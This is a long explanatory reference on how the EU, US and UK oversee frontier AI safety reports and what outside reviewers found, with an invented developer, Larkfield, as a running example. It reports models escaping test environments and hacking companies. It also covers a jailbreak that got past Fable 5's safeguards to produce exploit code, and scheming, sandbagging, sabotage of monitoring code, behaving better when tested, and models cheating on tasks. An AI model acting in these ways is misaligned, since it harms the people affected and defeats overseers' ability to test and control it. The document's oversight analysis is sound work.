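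The European Commission announced the Scientific Panel's first 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs it. The members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

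During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that someone could reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban doesn't cover past jobs. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI before he joined the panel. Deciding which contracts could affect a member's independence also takes judgement, because AI companies hire many of the organisations that know most about testing models.

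Small groups of the panel's 60 members normally do its work. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Under the 2025 regulation, the panel's rules of procedure determine how it votes on opinions. These rules may allow a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.

The regulation doesn't require the panel to record dissent or publish votes. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material, but three members could write an opinion without the other 57 objecting. Readers might therefore be unable to tell whether the experts agreed about Larkfield's trial. The panel's rules of procedure, which have to be public, could add these requirements.

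A "qualified alert" requires more explicit agreement, with support from at least a simple majority of the panel's members (31 of 60). Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the group with stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. Members can begin work on one without a request from the Office, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the Office has requested.

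The 31 members who vote for an alert may not have seen the most important evidence. The rapporteur can request confidential documents from a developer only if a third of the panel's members authorise it, and the AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them. In a vote on Larkfield, the other members would have to rely on these three colleagues' account of the test logs, which confidentiality rules might limit.

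Neither an opinion nor an alert binds the Commission. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Commission could therefore overrule a large majority of its own experts without explaining why, although that would be politically awkward if the vote became known.

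*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year between August 2025, when developers' duties began, and August 2026, when its own powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only two months before that year ended.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent separate requests about copyright and transparency to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

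Other reports blur this distinction. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also put the number at more than 30, but said the requests dealt with copyright as well as safety. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, most of the replies would help the Office with copyright, and very few with judging a safety report. The Commission did not name the companies at first. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them.

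The next requests followed a series of incidents in which AI models escaped from tests. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

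On October 9, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control. It then contributed questions to new information requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether any had affected the EU. It also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The last question comes close to an adequacy review, because a developer that has changed its risk assessment after an incident will probably have to explain what was wrong with the old one.

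These requests may also test the act's scope. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, whereas the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission would have less power over a model while the developer is collecting most of the evidence for its safety report.

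The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on November 23. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it needs scientific advice. The members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Developers might eventually learn from this work what a good test looks like, but the panel was still planning it. The Commission's notice of November 25 mentions no finding, corrective measure or fine against OpenAI or Anthropic.

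### Whose definitions?

The Office may have strong powers, but Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it is enforcing the act using definitions it has little control over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they can present these decisions as purely technical.

Martino Lena takes an example from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model. In some tests of dangerous abilities, the model refused to do the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it had been willing. This makes it less likely that an ability is missed, but it sometimes credits the model with one it doesn't have. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible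 and that the company partly disclosed it, but she objects that nothing obliges a developer to identify such a decision as a choice. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make these judgements, so that developers have to explain each one and outsiders can compare them.

Virkkunen had defended the act a few weeks earlier, in remarks that address part of this criticism. Arab48 reported her saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, that the Commission would draw on the panel's recommendations, and that it would guide companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Such guidance could settle how to count a refusal. The Office can also use its own definitions when it evaluates a model under Article 92, and the Code does not let developers decide for themselves what is state of the art.

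Martino Lena's argument is harder to answer on acceptable risk, because developers write their own criteria for it. Virkkunen told reporters in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. Few companies would describe a model that way in a Model Report, and a developer with lenient criteria could honestly call the same model acceptable. The Office would then have to argue that the criteria were inadequate, and neither the act nor the Code gives it a limit to compare them with.

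### Access to the models

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask developers to let it test their models. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official who said larger developers had been hesitant to share information. The problem became public in the spring, when Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not yet begun to discuss access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed.

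Virkkunen answered that the problem would end when the new powers applied. According to Agence Europe, she said that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory from August. Anthropic had by then offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The law now supports her on access, since the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it for an evaluation.

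Even with a legal right of access, the Office faces practical difficulties. It has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and the Commission has to specify what access it wants and set a deadline. Developers release new models every few months, so a thorough evaluation could easily finish after the developer has replaced the model. The Office also needs staff who can do the evaluations. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, and they have to deal with every developer of advanced models on the EU market.

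## What can the US federal government and the UK do about a weak safety report?

Neither the US federal government nor the UK has an official whose job is to decide whether a developer's safety report is good enough. Both employ scientists who test frontier models, but only when the developers agree. In June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it objected to a way around the models' safeguards, not to anything in a safety report.

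### What CAISI can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it test new models, often before release. CAISI can measure what a model can do, try to get past its safeguards and tell the developer what it found. It can't require a developer to hand over a model or a test log, or to rewrite a report. An executive order of June 2026 kept this voluntary approach. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the order as focusing on "voluntary preclearance".

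The developer also supplies much of what the testers need. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government partners early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also offered computing power for the tests and engineers to work alongside the officials.

If Larkfield, the invented developer, had a similar agreement, CAISI could run a bigger trial than Larkfield's 24-person one and might find that the model helps novices a great deal. CAISI could tell Larkfield and its own superiors in the Commerce Department, but Larkfield could still release the model with the original report.

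### Auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

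The outside auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which mostly means whether its safeguards work. An auditor at Larkfield would probably check that the filter for dangerous biology questions blocks what it is meant to block. The auditor could arguably examine the 24-person trial too, since monitoring a model's capabilities is one of the controls. But none of the four commitments requires anyone to compare the trial with Larkfield's published conclusion, and none requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

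Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

The Accord can't be enforced because it is a statement of principles. Congress didn't pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation, and it sets no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or none. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

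### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

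On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using both models. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone. The department let some trusted US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

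The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela (15 CFR 744.22). The other lets an agency place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 USC 4817(b)(1)). The regulation fits the order poorly, because the order covered foreigners from every country and the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models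 would serve.

A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that foreign companies can extract the technology by training their own models on a large number of Fable 5's answers. However, engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software too, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover compiled software.

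Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government, though he wrote before the letter became public. He called the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for instance, cyberattack tools. The Harvard essay responds that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted it.

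Neither side's account suggests that officials assessed Anthropic's safety report before they acted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a different account in defending the order. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

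The two sides therefore disagreed about how much the jailbroken model would help an attacker. Anthropic tested the technique on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product while losing customers because of the order, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

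Even a neutral tester would have had no accepted scale to use. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, which leaves governments without an agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting one that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
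- how much skilled work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Once the order was in force, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it acted.

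Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). "Approve" is a surprising word, since no federal law requires approval for a model. In an earlier letter, Lutnick said only that he had determined "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

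The episode left the government with more influence than its formal powers suggest. A developer that could lose its foreign customers in an afternoon has good reason to listen if CAISI criticizes a 24-person trial. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for future models, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government.

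### Who would decide under the federal proposals?

Several organisations have proposed a proper federal system, and they disagree most about who should have the last word on a developer's evidence.

OpenAI would leave the release decision with the developer. Under the blueprint it published on June 2, 2026, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not block the release, so Larkfield could release its model even if CAISI found its evidence worthless. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

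Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days later. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, which is why Khan compares the system to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have this power when outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Officials would make the decision, with much of the evidence coming from outside experts.

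In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the federal government check both whether a developer follows its own framework ("compliance assurance") and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards ("adequacy assurance"). Private assessors accredited by the government could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but the government would never delegate the judgement on adequacy.

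The regulator would use its own judgement to write the standards after considering companies' practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research, so it wouldn't have to wait for the industry to agree. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks why their tests are sufficient, and Larkfield would struggle to do that for a trial with twelve people in each group. ARI also suggests that a developer should stop further development or deployment until any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate has been resolved. Scientific disagreement would then delay release, whereas under OpenAI's plan the developer could proceed despite it.

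Senior officials could order a developer to halt work or recall a model because of a danger that the standards didn't anticipate. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. A badly designed safety trial would not be enough evidence by itself, because it leaves the size of the danger unknown.

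Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. The companies' influence over it would matter a great deal, because whoever writes the tests decides much of what counts as adequate evidence.

### The missing methods

Khan's paper shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint and comments on it provision by provision. Her main objection is also that the plan depends on measurements that don't exist yet. She argues that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems). She thinks the same is true even of help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where developers have been running tests for years.

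OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods, and says that for self-improvement CAISI should work with developers, academics and other governments. Khan objects that the companies being measured would then help write the measurements. CAISI would be the formal author, but it would rely on the companies' data and expertise, and the results would carry the authority of a government body. She accepts that CAISI has to consult the companies, since they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Her conditions are that CAISI publishes its methods, has independent experts validate them and keeps the final say over the text.

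The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could work. OpenAI recommends building up CAISI in stages, but this would prevent a gap only if the state laws stayed in force until the last stage was complete. ARI's proposal would avoid the problem by letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

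Khan also questions the plan to build a private market of certified assessors. Governments usually need such a market when there are too many products for officials to check, but she counts roughly five frontier developers. Officials could assess those directly, which might be quicker and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. A draft House bill implies funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year, but she expects recruiting experts to be the hard part because AI companies can pay them much more.

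Her objection about methods also applies to ARI's blueprint. A regulator can set a minimum standard for loss-of-control tests without consensus, but it would have to defend a standard that many competent researchers might reject. ARI accepts this and relies on regular revision, with the rule that no revision may reduce the public's margin of safety.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has a strong reputation for testing and takes part in some of the most important pre-release tests. Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation.

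No other British authority makes up for this. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that UK regulators can't test AI systems before release or prevent a release they consider too risky. Most existing law applies only once someone uses a system, and puts responsibility on the user rather than the developer. If AISI's scientists thought Larkfield's trial proved nothing, they could tell the company and advise ministers, but neither AISI nor any regulator could stop the model's release.

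The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, November 18, 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, four of which directly concern safety reports.

- Access. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before its release.
- Verification. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release an unsafe model, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.
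- Evidence before release. No law requires developers to produce a safety assessment for independent scrutiny before they deploy a high-risk system.
- Power to stop. If AISI and a developer reach different conclusions about a model, the developer's decision stands.

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposal for Parliament to create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could order outside checks on a developer's safety claims, halt risky training or tests, postpone or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system would require a new assessment.

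Few of the American proposals divide the decision as the committee does. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. For Larkfield, AISI would advise on whether the trial supported the conclusion, and ministers would already have decided how much help to novices was too much. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator might also preserve its good relations with developers, who may speak less freely to scientists who can punish them.

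A British regulator would still have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. The UK could keep a model off its own market, but it might have trouble obtaining test logs from a company with no British office. It could do even less about a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

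A select committee can only recommend. The government normally has two months to respond, which would make its answer due in January 2027.

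## What have outside reviewers found in real safety reports, and do they agree?

Researchers outside the companies have begun reviewing real safety reports, though they have no power to stop a release. In the most detailed reviews so far, they found important parts of the evidence too weak to support the developer's conclusion, even when they thought the conclusion was probably right.

The reviewers often raise similar objections, but they apply different standards. There is little evidence on whether two teams would reach the same verdict on the same report.

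### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want. To cause such harm, a model would have to be good at avoiding human oversight and understand its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough.

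*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined the safety case. The authors came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The team knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

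The team worked from published documents, mainly the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to any internal hazard analysis, so DeepMind may have done some of the work they found missing.

They used a method called Assurance 2.0, under which a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. A defeater is a reason a step in the argument might fail. The review went roughly as follows.

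1. The reviewers studied safety-case methods. Each then read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
2. They worked out what the case covered and which decision it supported. Two of them checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.
3. They drew a model of the whole system, including the software around the AI model and the people overseeing it.
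4. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
5. They searched for counterexamples, read the literature DeepMind had cited, and asked whether the test results were more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false.
6. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case.

Some of the gaps they found concern what DeepMind was claiming. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper it had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

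DeepMind also wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model. The term could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A reviewer would want much stronger evidence for company-wide use than for use by a few teams.

The reviewers then questioned a central premise, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from it that a model would need to match the stealthiest humans to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to two incidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold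 for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, is a good counterexample.

They also described ways in which a model could do damage without much stealth. For example, a model that helps write DeepMind's monitoring software could introduce small blind spots, which a more capable successor could exploit months later. Engineers who rely too heavily on AI could weaken the same software even if the model had no bad intentions. The team rated the plausibility of this sort of deliberate sabotage as low to moderate and rising. They based this judgement on brainstorming, and nobody had observed a model doing it.

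DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about the model's performance on particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The reviewers described the system as having eleven components, such as memory, tools and safety monitors, and the tests covered only the language model. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Larkfield's trial, which used written plans, has a similar weakness.

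DeepMind listed some defeaters itself and still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate how much risk these left. It also didn't say what would make the case expire. The reviewers considered this a serious omission because developers are trying to improve abilities, such as planning and awareness of context, that would undermine the argument.

This list is long partly because of how the reviewers worked. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, a technique meant to counteract a developer's bias towards its own product. They also held the case to the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, which was too strict if DeepMind published the case only as research. They did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and the argument's weak points.

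Barrett and colleagues concluded that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind. If they are right, most other frontier safety cases would fail the same review. A regulator that adopted their standard would have to block nearly every advanced model or accept weaker evidence than the nuclear and aviation industries do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, had much better access to Anthropic. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it published reviews of three Anthropic risk assessments. Two covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and the third covered models automating scientific research.

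METR rates each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection creates real uncertainty about a claim, while a critical one would probably change the main conclusion. METR rated none of its objections in these reviews as critical.

| Subject and date of review | METR's view of the conclusion | Main objection | Effect of Anthropic's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might hide simple harmful reasoning | Objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9, including some new ones |
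| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Tests might miss bad behaviour, and little evidence limited what the model could do | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor objections |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from elsewhere | A staff survey could not support the conclusion | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor objection in anticipation of changes |

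For the first review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and sample data from its tests. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on, though METR couldn't publish the answers.

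METR found Anthropic's reasoning mostly clear. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, partly because the model writes out its reasoning as it works. METR replied that simple harmful reasoning might never appear in that text, but thought this was unlikely to create a serious sabotage risk, given the model's limited abilities.

The second review was more critical. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6 might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it and behaved better than usual. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with five for the model's predecessor. The comparison wasn't rigorous, because METR had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. METR still thought Anthropic's tests had missed some low-severity bad behaviour and could have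 missed more. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the tests.

Private information sometimes changed METR's view in unexpected ways. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and the model was probably less capable than reported. This information, which readers of the original report did not have, made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about mistakes elsewhere in the report.

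### A survey of 16 employees

Much of Anthropic's evidence on automated research came from a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Initially, three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

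In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. While working on its next review, it learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR therefore considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. METR had not discovered this during the March review, although its reviewers had read about the survey and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

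METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies more serious problems with the survey than the miscount. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR also doubted that employees could estimate the model's limits accurately, because its own controlled trials had shown that people judge the effect of AI on their work poorly.

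The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, which could have made them feel pressured to change their minds. METR saw no reason to think this had happened in the summaries it was shown.

Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even with a perfect survey. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but a model could still speed up AI development dramatically by running all the experiments while humans chose the research direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields of science.

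METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. Its own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough to automate a dangerous field of science, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of this happening. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it probably would have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It made a similar admission about the sabotage report in March, saying that weeks of public use without a major incident had increased its confidence (METR, 2026).

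Evidence from public use arrives too late to inform a decision about release. A reviewer judging the same survey the day before launch might have reached a different verdict. METR's agreement is also less useful as a precedent because the next model may be capable enough that a few months of public use without incident would be poor evidence of safety.

The survey involves two of the faults in the table at the start of this reference. The miscount made a statement inaccurate, and the poor questions left the conclusion unsupported. An official could more easily pursue the miscount under the state acts, if it was material and unreasonable, but the poor questions matter more for estimating the risk.

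### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic improved its documents in response to METR's objections. After METR's first review, for example, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. After a draft of the second review, Anthropic revised the sabotage report, and METR dropped its objection that the report hadn't specified clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

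Most of these changes made the report clearer or its argument stronger, but some of METR's recommendations would require more than rewriting the report. METR wanted Anthropic to monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. It also recommended replacing the 16-person survey with more rigorous tests that could show what the model was unable to do.

An outside review can therefore leave a company with a much better report about a model that is as risky as before. The revision is still useful if it reveals a weakness that the original hid. But if the company has only rephrased an overconfident sentence, fewer objections don't mean there is less risk. METR publishes its reviews of both the original and revised versions, so readers can see what changed.

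### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic had the right to veto each of METR's 2026 reviews of its work but vetoed neither. METR had to reword only one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR considers the general veto part of the pilot stage and wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive information in future.

A company's veto over publication can distort the public record even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid losing months of work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such clauses encourage companies to take part but also let them keep adverse findings from the public. The paper describes a better arrangement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies provided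 non-public information and let METR publish without their approval.

Even under that arrangement, METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission. It said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the missing information wasn't important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, much as they would otherwise have to trust the companies.

A company can also go without an outside review. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the company's August 2026 report but had not.

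Because access varies so much, a reader learns very little from the words "independently reviewed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. The levels depend on what the auditors can see, how much they take on trust and whether they examine the whole company.

| Level | What it offers | Status |
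|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mainly about a particular system and with more reliance on the company's information | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
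| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably closest to the first level. METR saw confidential documents and questioned staff, but relied on Anthropic's summaries for important facts, such as what happened in the follow-up conversations. The DeepMind review doesn't really fit on the scale, because Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring deep access to non-public information, which its reviewers didn't have. They could find flaws in the published argument but couldn't check whether DeepMind had described its tests truthfully.

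The missing top level matters for any law that relies on auditors. If Larkfield wanted to hide a failed trial, an auditor working at the first level could easily miss it. No current method would let an auditor promise that the company hadn't deceived them in some important way. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to develop one.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

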